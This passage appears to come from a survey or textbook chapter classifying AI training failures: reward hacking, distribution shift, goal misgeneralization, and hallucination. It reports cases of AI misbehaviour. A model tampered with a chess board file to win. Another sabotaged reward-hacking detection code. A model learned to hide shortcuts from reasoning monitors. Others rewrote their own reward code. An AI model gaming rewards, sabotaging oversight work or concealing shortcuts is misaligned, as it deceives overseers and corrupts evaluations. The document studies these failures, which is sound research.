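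One solution is to specify a baseline policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the corrected reward function, and proves that the corrected function and the intended reward are unhackable for these two. For a language model, the obvious baseline would be a copy saved before reward training. The investigator would still need people, or a better measure than the proxy, to judge whether the saved copy or the trained model gives better answers.

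The theorem does not cover how much damage an exploit does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a slight error in the reward can do a great deal. In its main example, an agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is valuable only as a step towards something else, or go on to the terminal goal. Reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can receive that reward again. Suppose the proxy also gives a small reward for the instrumental goal, so that staying there yields on average a twentieth of the terminal reward. This is more than the large but rare terminal reward averages over time, so an agent that maximises the proxy never goes on to the terminal goal, which is what the designers wanted.

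### Exploitation by language models

Language models also take shortcuts in tasks people give them after training. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, had models play chess against Stockfish, a far stronger chess program, and told them to win. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. In one case it edited the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

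Ward comments that nothing malfunctioned and that the models pursued the objective they had. This describes the symptom well but leaves its origin open. The models were not being trained during the games, so no reward was shaping their behaviour at the time. The instruction to win may have been too loose, since it left out the rule against tampering with the board. Rewards in earlier training may have favoured similar tricks. Those rewards may also have been correct, and the models may have carried an unwanted goal into a new setting, which would be goal misgeneralization. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) puts the three kinds of faulty reward under one heading and goal misgeneralization under another, and the 88% figure is compatible with either.

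The same limit applies to many tests for cheating. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes one in which a model has to optimise the solution to an algorithmic problem. A script that the model cannot edit times the result, and an automated rater measures the share of attempts in which the model cheated in some way. Developers can compare this rate between models without writing down R*, but it does not identify the training stage that taught the model to cheat.

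Cheating also makes the evidence used to classify any failure less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Researchers have to control the training to connect a behaviour to a reward. Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers started with a model trained only to predict the next word and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in invented documents or in instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks whose tests a model could pass without solving the problem. For example, a model could end the test program early with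 an exit code that signals success.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

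These results make it unclear what the class should include. The cheating on tests is reward exploitation by any definition, because the proxy rewarded passing tests, while the designers wanted working programs. The sabotage resulted from the same training but earned no reward there, so comparing scores on the coding tasks would not reveal it. It counts as reward exploitation only if the term covers everything that a faulty reward causes, rather than just behaviour that raises the score.

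Another Anthropic experiment suggests that the harm depended on both the faulty reward and the context in which the model earned it. The researchers kept the reward but added an instruction to the training prompts that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Other researchers have looked for the mechanism inside models, in features associated with a persona. Engineers can remove the cheating by closing the loophole in the tests, and can limit the wider misbehaviour by adding the instruction.

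Later studies suggest that such repairs can be incomplete. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that finetuning a model on synthetic documents, which are invented texts meant to instil beliefs, does not inoculate it against the wider misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training, behind triggers in the context. A model may pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a particular cue appears. The disappearance of a symptom after a repair is therefore not enough to show that the repair fixed its origin.

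### A penalty in the wrong place

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a failure with an unusually clear origin. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer. Developers read this text, or have another program read it, to look for signs of cheating.

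Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Tracking only the hacking-related terms would have made the penalty look effective.

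A rough calculation shows how misleading the fall in vocabulary was. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 open. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the features associated with them, there were 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut always passes the tests and earns 1 point, an honest attempt succeeds half the time and earns 0.5 on average, and mentioning a shortcut loses 0.6 points. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.4, less than an honest attempt, as the designers would wish, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns 1. Raising the penalty lowers the reward only for the mentioned shortcut. In the terms of Pan and colleagues, the penalty is a wrong stand-in because it applies to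 mentioning a shortcut rather than taking one.

Someone who saw only the model's behaviour would probably call it concealment. That word describes the symptom accurately, and it is useful because overseers who rely on the written reasoning will miss more shortcuts than before, whatever the cause. They should start checking the solutions directly. But the word also suggests an intention to hide something, and the figures give no evidence of one. A model that loses points for certain words will use them less, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

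Some experimental evidence supports classifying the origin of this failure as a "misplaced penalty". In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though the run was small and not part of any production model. It also suggests a direct repair, which is to keep the reasoning out of the scoring. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

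The penalty on suspicious reasoning does not explain why the model took shortcuts. It took them because of a second fault, which was that shortcuts could pass the tests. Keeping the reasoning out of the scoring would not fix those tests, and it might not make a model that had already finished training open about its shortcuts again. An engineer would also have to fix the tests, then check whether the model mentioned any shortcuts it still took. If the engineer treated the model's silence as the fault and added a new penalty on suspicious reasoning, that would repeat the original mistake and could make the problem worse.

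## Failures under changed conditions

A system trained with a correct reward and accurate data can still fail when people use it in conditions that differ from those of its training. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The moved bridge in the lava world was a simple case. To put a failure in this class, an investigator needs to know what the training contained, what the system encountered afterwards, and which differences caused the failure.

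### What can change

Suppose a system receives an input x and has to give an answer y. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

The standard kinds of shift differ in which part changes:

- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes, so some inputs become more common, while P(y | x) stays the same. The skin-cancer app that met more dark skin than in its training is an example.
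- **Label shift:** P(y) changes, while P(x | y) stays the same. During an outbreak a disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change.
- **Concept shift, or concept drift:** P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion and becomes slang for something good.

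"Sick" is such a word. A program might label a product review negative if it contains "sick" and positive otherwise. The numbers below are invented, and each row covers 1,000 reviews.

| Conditions | "Sick": negative / positive | No "sick": negative / positive | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 120 / 80 | 80 / 720 | 840 |
| Covariate shift | 300 / 200 | 50 / 450 | 750 |
| Label shift | 300 / 50 | 200 / 450 | 750 |
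| Concept shift | 30 / 170 | 80 / 720 | 750 |

Accuracy falls from 84% to 75% in all three cases, but the repairs differ. After the concept shift, an engineer should drop the rule, since calling every review positive would get 890 right. After the other two shifts, the rule is still the best one based on this single word, and the program should use other words too.

Concept shift is also the hardest of the three to notice. The share of new reviews containing "sick" rises from 20% to 50% under the covariate shift and to 35% under the label shift, so counting the word is enough to reveal either one. Under the concept shift the share stays at 20%, so somebody has to read and label some of the new reviews to detect the change.

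The kinds of shift are not fully separate. In the label-shift row, P(x) and P(y | x) also change. The share of reviews containing "sick" that are negative, for example, rises from 60% to 86%. The row counts as label shift because the word still appears in 60% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones, as it did in training.

### Damaged images and hard ones

Much of the research on covariate shift uses images. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published a standard benchmark of common corruptions, which are ordinary kinds of damage such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. The tester adds the damage to a picture that already has a correct label, so if the system recognises the clean picture but not the blurred one, the blur caused the error.

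Naturally occurring hard examples are unaltered pictures that systems tend to get wrong, perhaps because a familiar object appears in an odd place. Unlike adversarial inputs, they are not designed to cause errors. The origin of these failures is harder to establish because there is no clean version of the picture to compare with. Testers also often find such examples by keeping the pictures that an existing model got wrong, and this selection by itself lowers scores.

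The drop can be large even for models with very broad training. On *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, the older model GPT-4o answered 93% of questions correctly on ordinary material, 58% on a set outside the usual distribution, and 42% on a harder set of that kind. Prompting a Gemini model to reason step by step raised its score on ordinary material from 88% to 92%, but its score on the easier unusual set fell from 52% to 50%.

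### When competence survives

In all these examples the system gets worse at its task. Goal misgeneralization is a special case in which the system remains competent but no longer pursues the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define it as occurring when an agent earns low reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to maximise some other reward.

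Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

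During training, the agent earned the same reward for going to the coin as for going to the end of the level, so the reward didn't favor learning one over the other. When the experimenters placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often.

Instead of seeking the coin, the agent might have learned to head for the end wall or just to move right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin. So the agent's "goal" is a summary of its behavior and need not correspond to any single thing inside it.

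In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agent moved through a maze, collecting keys and earning a reward for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the edge of the screen.

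Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They added a condition: the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, in the sense that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. They do not require a "desire" or any internal representation of a goal. Their main examples are these:

| System | In training | New conditions | Result |
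|---|---|---|---|
| Monster world | Episodes last 25 steps; apples earn points, monsters cost them, shields destroy monsters | Episodes last 200 steps, and the monsters are often gone | It went on collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Tree world | An agent that never stops learning earns a point for each tree it chops | The agent's own skill makes trees scarce | It cut down almost everything and earned almost nothing for a long time |
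| Gopher, a language model | Ten worked examples in the prompt, each with two unknown variables | A sum with no unknowns | It asked "What's 6?" before it answered |
| Navigation agent | A partner visits coloured spheres in the right order | The partner visits them in a wrong order | It followed the partner and did far worse than moving at random |

The navigation agent also shows the difference between losing a goal and losing a skill. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a misleading partner, it crossed the obstacles expertly but kept collecting penalties.

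*Goal Misgeneralization* also applies the idea to image classifiers, such as a skin-lesion program that was more likely to report cancer if the photograph contained a ruler. Saying that the program relies on rulers conveys as much as saying that it has a goal of detecting them. The word "goal" is more useful for the navigation agent, because the agent steers round new obstacles towards the same outcome.

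The distinction affects how a failure can be repaired. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of its surroundings and a learned estimate of reward. A better model of the surroundings would make the system less clumsy, but if the reward estimate is biased, it would also make the system better at pursuing the wrong thing. In the monster world, more varied training worked. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experience of a world without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

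### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

The definition shows that an agent could learn the wrong goal, but not which goal it will learn. Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Most agents trained in two stages, with a different object in each. They then tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects, some in colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

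Goals from the first stage persisted after the second. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and in about 90% of untested pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. A simple model of how training changes a few underlying preferences also predicted the choices well, using only the training history.

It is less clear how far such rules carry over. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape.

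### Language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar repeated the coin experiment with language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. In training, the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

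The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose option A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. A copy trained with shuffled options got 67% right.

The mathematical skill often remained. A second model graded the written reasoning of the somewhat larger Qwen2.5-3B and found that in 66% of all answers, the reasoning supported the right option but Qwen chose a wrong one. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put the share at 19%. For the copy trained with shuffled options, the two figures were 6% and 0%.

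The habit also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a question with a harmful option and an honest one. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first version might have diagnosed bad values, but the choice came from a preference for a position. Another 200 training steps with shuffled options helped unevenly. On 50 questions from other subjects, two of the retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time.

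In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a failure into a model. They first trained it to imitate two characters. "Alice" correctly answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions when labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

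If the model follows policy i with weight wᵢ, and that policy receives an average reward of rᵢ in training, the model's average reward is Σ wᵢrᵢ. Training raises this average by moving weight to the policies with the highest rᵢ, whatever they do outside training, which explains the result. The experimenters planted both policies, so the result shows that training can select a behaviour that fails elsewhere, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

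Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophic ones. Thorstad argues that broad training narrows the range of misgeneralization and that many known examples depend on very simple systems. When Thorstad described the keys-and-chests game to GPT-4o, it rejected hoarding keys as a poor strategy. The larger Qwen2.5 models partly support this objection, since they mostly kept solving the problems. But size did not fully determine the result, as Llama 3.1-8B fell to 31% accuracy. A model's ability to explain the right goal is also weak evidence that it will pursue that goal, because many of the models that chose A had just worked out the correct answer.

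### Scoring the bad behaviour

Reward exploitation and goal misgeneralization can look alike, since in both a capable system does something its designers did not want. Langosco and colleagues note a difference that can serve as a test. An exploit scores well on the training reward, whereas a misgeneralized goal scores badly. An investigator can use this as follows:

1. Check that the system still acts competently. If it has broken down, the failure is one of capability.
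2. Score the bad behaviour with the training reward.
3. Score the behaviour the designers wanted, in the same situation.
4. If the bad behaviour scores at least as well, suspect the reward. If it scores much worse, suspect generalization.

The car that stopped on the ramp raised the average speed, so the failure came from the reward. The CoinRun agent earned nothing for running past a coin worth 10 points, which suggests a generalization failure. Choosing A when the answer is C also suggests one. Mishra and colleagues use "reward hacking" in their title, but by this test their models show goal misgeneralization, the term they use in their abstract.

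The procedure requires less than comparing R with R*, because the investigator has to recognise the behaviour as bad but does not have to write down the intended reward for every situation. The competence check is harder to make precise. Langosco and colleagues tried a formal version that compares how well an agent's path fits goal-seeking with how well it fits a fixed set of reactions. In a small grid, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-seeking, and 0.07 for one that wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

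### Where the score misleads

The training reward often has no definite value in the new conditions, though the procedure assumes that it does. In the maze with the yellow gem, nobody had decided whether the agent should pursue yellow things or lines. Langosco and colleagues classify its choice of the gem as goal misgeneralization only because they assume it was meant to collect lines.

Human ratings raise the same problem. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on people's preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, and it learned to answer every question informatively. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred that answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such cases, and Shah, Varma and colleagues left the classification open. A reward model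 would score the answer, but the question may lie outside that model's training too.

A deployed model may receive no reward, only a user's instructions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore separates reward hacking during training from exploiting a badly specified task after training. Scoring the chess models by whether they won would test them against the instruction to win, not against the rewards that had shaped them.

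The online post *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes asking instead whether incorrect rewards in training or the system's inductive biases (its leanings towards some solutions over others) caused the behaviour. This avoids having to score situations that never occurred in training, since rewards that were never given cannot have influenced the system. Answering the question requires evidence about causes, such as a second training run with corrected rewards, and people's intuitions are a poor substitute. The online post *Pop quiz* describes two scenarios put to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most blamed the reward in one and almost all blamed generalization in the other, although the scenarios differed only in how much information they gave.

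A different problem arises when training never distinguished the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes this formally. If all rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the wrong goal lowers the reward in a share α of training levels, then an agent that always pursues the wrong goal scores at most α below the best possible average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore produce this agent if α is no larger than ε.

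If the reward function would give the behavior a low score in the new conditions, the reward function is not at fault. But more training with the same reward on the same levels might change nothing, because those levels don't tell the goals apart. Whether this counts as bad generalization or as an incomplete specification depends on whether the specification includes the choice of levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, where the feedback is incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is correct but consistent with several goals.

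Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose repeatedly choosing training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If a mouse always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, for example, the training procedure selects levels with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that an agent close to optimal by this standard also does nearly as well as possible under any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, current methods reduced the failure but did not always eliminate it. The remedy also requires the reward to be correct in those rare levels, where designers may have made mistakes.

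Both faults can also occur together. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, models trained on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with minor exploits such as flattery. Some then rewrote the code that computed their own reward, which training had never taught them to do. Shah and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on AGI safety, treat this as a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The rewritten code gives a high score but the original may not, so the score depends on which version the investigator uses.

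Such cases are hard to repair as well as to classify. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the models tampered in less than 1% of attempts on new tasks, but neither retraining against the earlier exploits nor training for harmlessness eliminated the tampering. According to the review, such an artificial series of tasks may not arise in practice. The sabotage in Anthropic's coding experiment has a similar structure. It earned no reward, so the procedure would classify it as a generalization failure, even though a faulty reward had set it off.

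### What counts as outside the training distribution

In CoinRun, anyone can list the coin's positions in training and check whether a new one is among them. This is harder for a language model, because its training text covers much of the written web and outsiders usually cannot search it. Looking for exact matches would not help much anyway, since almost any long prompt is new word for word. The question about Adam Kalai's birthday is of a type inside the distribution, because the web is full of birthdays, but the date itself may have been missing from the training text.

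*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for such models, so it starts with a small model trained from scratch on synthetic children's stories that should contain no typing errors. Adding typing errors to a chosen share of the words then produces a shift of known size. This is like blurring an image, but it is possible only because the training text is so limited.

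*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead measures the shift from a reference prompt. If the reference task is to identify a book from a passage of 10 to 64 words, a passage of 128 words counts as out of distribution. This definition is clear, but the model has certainly processed longer passages in training, so a failure on a 128-word passage would not show that the input was unlike the training data.

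A language model also has several training distributions, one for each stage. Multiple-choice questions with the answer at B, C or D are common on the web, so Mishra and colleagues' models had probably seen them in next-word training. Such questions were outside the distribution only for the reinforcement learning that followed. Barzdukas and colleagues likewise describe a shift relative to later training, whose selected tasks cover a much narrower range than the tasks in deployment.

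Time provides a clearer boundary, because no model can have trained on text written after its training ended. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that improved on tasks marked 2025 when trained on them but remained poor at tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on the 2027 tasks. If a developer kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks, it would still perform poorly on the following year's.

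An investigator therefore only needs to name a training stage and a property that was constant in it, then vary that property and keep everything else the same. They don't need to ask whether an input is outside the training distribution as a whole. Mishra and colleagues used this method when they moved the harmful option from A to B without changing its wording.

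## Failures predicted from next-word training

Mishra and colleagues could test for a position habit because they had put every right answer at option A themselves. Outsiders have no such control over the first training stage of a company's model, but its task and the general character of its data are public knowledge. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used those two facts to work out which tasks should be hard for a system that learns to predict the next word (called autoregression), and then tested models on those tasks.

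### Deriving what should be hard

McCoy and colleagues call their method teleological, after the Greek word for a goal, and they borrow it from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on hidden seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this. For a language model, the equivalent facts are the training task (next-word prediction), the training data (Internet text) and the architecture (a neural network, which learns statistical patterns from examples). Together they imply that the model has learned the statistics of word sequences on the Internet. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that three probabilities would affect accuracy, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant:

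- **Task probability:** how often Internet text illustrates the task.
- **Output probability:** how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text.
- **Input probability:** how likely the text of the question is. They expected this to matter less than the other two.

The prediction about outputs comes from Bayes' rule. The model has to find the most probable output for a given input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

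The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second is how common the answer is as text. Only one answer to a coded message fits, so the first factor should be zero for every other candidate and the second should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are imperfect, so it still gives wrong answers a little probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coded word stands for "chanted". The model's estimate of the fit is 0.6 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying each word's fit by its relative likelihood gives 0.6 for "chanted" and 5 for "changed", which favors the wrong word by about eight to one. GPT-4 made this mistake with a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's task has this form, not that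 the model carries out this calculation internally.

Rare tasks should be hard because the model has had few examples to learn from. Rare inputs should be hard mainly when answering correctly depends on having seen that exact input before. For example, the model can't work out a person's birthday from their name.

### The cipher experiments

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common in online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers.

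McCoy and colleagues varied the output probability by using three sets of sentences. The first was 100 sentences from a news site. For the second, they replaced some words in those sentences with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, and for the third, they shuffled the words of the second. They encoded all three sets in rot-13, told the models which cipher it was, and showed them a worked example. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

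To vary the task probability, McCoy and colleagues kept the ordinary sentences and changed the shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% of them with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 (the one Julius Caesar used) and about half with a shift of 13. It stayed below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, including 2, which is no more complicated than 1 or 3. Contrary to the prediction, GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text they searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents, but outsiders cannot check this.

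They ran similar comparisons on other tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Probability varied | Task | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Task | Join the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
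| Input | Encode a sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Give a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order, and web text mentions the two orders about equally often. This suggests that reversing the order does not in itself make a task much harder.

The errors also tended toward more common text, as predicted. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in ordinary sentences to a similar-looking but implausible one. For example, they changed "others" to "otters" in a sentence about the need to collaborate with others, and GPT-4 wrote "others". Both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, restored the plausible sentence more often than they gave the correct one. With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode at all, it turned a message about a professor into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This is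 what one would expect if the input gave the model almost no guidance and its answer depended on how common the text was.

These figures are for models from June 2023. A later version of the study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues' *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found largely the same pattern. Claude 3 was a partial exception because it decoded some rare shifts well, but it too did especially well with a shift of 13.

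### What remained after reasoning training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy still depended on the probability of the output. On the cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

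The effect of task probability had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. To check whether the tests had merely become too easy, McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder. They had o1 sort lists in which every word began with "i" and compared shifts of 12 and 13 on less probable sentences. o1 then did better on the common version of both tasks again. OpenAI hides o1's intermediate steps but reports their length, and o1 used far more of them on second letters, the rarer task, than on first letters, even though it was almost equally accurate on both.

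By 2026 researchers needed much more unusual tasks to produce large gaps. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 programming problems to be solved in five "esoteric" languages, which people invent as curiosities. One example is Whitespace, which consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The code-sharing site GitHub has 340 to 60,000 times as many projects in Python as in each of these languages. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. The highest score in any of the five languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, although the models had the documentation and, in that test, up to five rounds of feedback from running their code.

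This is weaker evidence about training frequency than the ciphers provide, because esoteric languages are deliberately awkward as well as rare, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. The ciphers avoid this problem because a shift of 12 is as simple as a shift of 13. Rarity alone also does not explain the order of the scores. In their data, Befunge-98 had 86 projects and the highest score, Brainfuck had 2,028 projects and a lower score, and Whitespace had 125 projects and a score of zero.

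A follow-up paper, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra's *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six models in four of the languages as coding agents, with files, a command line and the means to run programs. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, according to Vaughan's *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026). The strongest agents mostly wrote a program to generate the code instead of writing the rare language themselves (Vaughan, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Escape Unfamiliar Languages*, 2026).

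The agents avoided the failure by turning a rare task into a common one, so their success does not contradict the prediction. McCoy and colleagues had expected this of models that can run code. But tools alone were not enough, because another model, Kimi K2.5, had the same kind of access and solved only 11.3%.

### Why fitting text produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues mathematically explain the birthday result in the table above (99% for famous people and 23% for obscure ones). An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends that argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

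Kalai and colleagues begin with an easier task than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a judge, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

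error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements it rates above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text. Next-word training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

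The formula holds because both kinds of misclassification lead to errors in the output. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a high probability and will sometimes write it. If it classifies a valid statement as an error, it gives that statement too little probability. A calibrated model has to put the missing probability on other low-probability statements, most of which are false. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so a model can produce false statements without having been trained on any.

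### A worked example

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%, is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So about 200 of the next 1,000 birthday questions of the same kind should concern people whose birthday the model has never encountered. If the model names a date for each of these people, each guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so about 199 of the 200 will be wrong.

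Kalai and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training statements. With N at 100 million this comes to 0.18 − δ, or about 180 errors in 1,000 questions for a calibrated model. With N at one million, the same formula guarantees only about 77. The facts seen once are thus mainly a gauge of how many facts the model has never seen. A model may well have memorised a birthday that it met a single time.

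So far the example covers next-word training only. Developers then train the model further and compare it with others on benchmarks, which are standard tests. Suppose it knows 800 of the 1,000 birthdays and has no idea about the other 200. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a share t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t at 75% the penalty is 3 points (they print 2, but their formula gives 3). The expected scores are:

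| Scoring | Guess the other 200 | Say "I don't know" 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, otherwise 0 | 800.5 | 800 |
| 1 point if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 202 | 800 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. They want the makers of these benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, since a separate hallucination test would do little while the main rankings still reward guessing.

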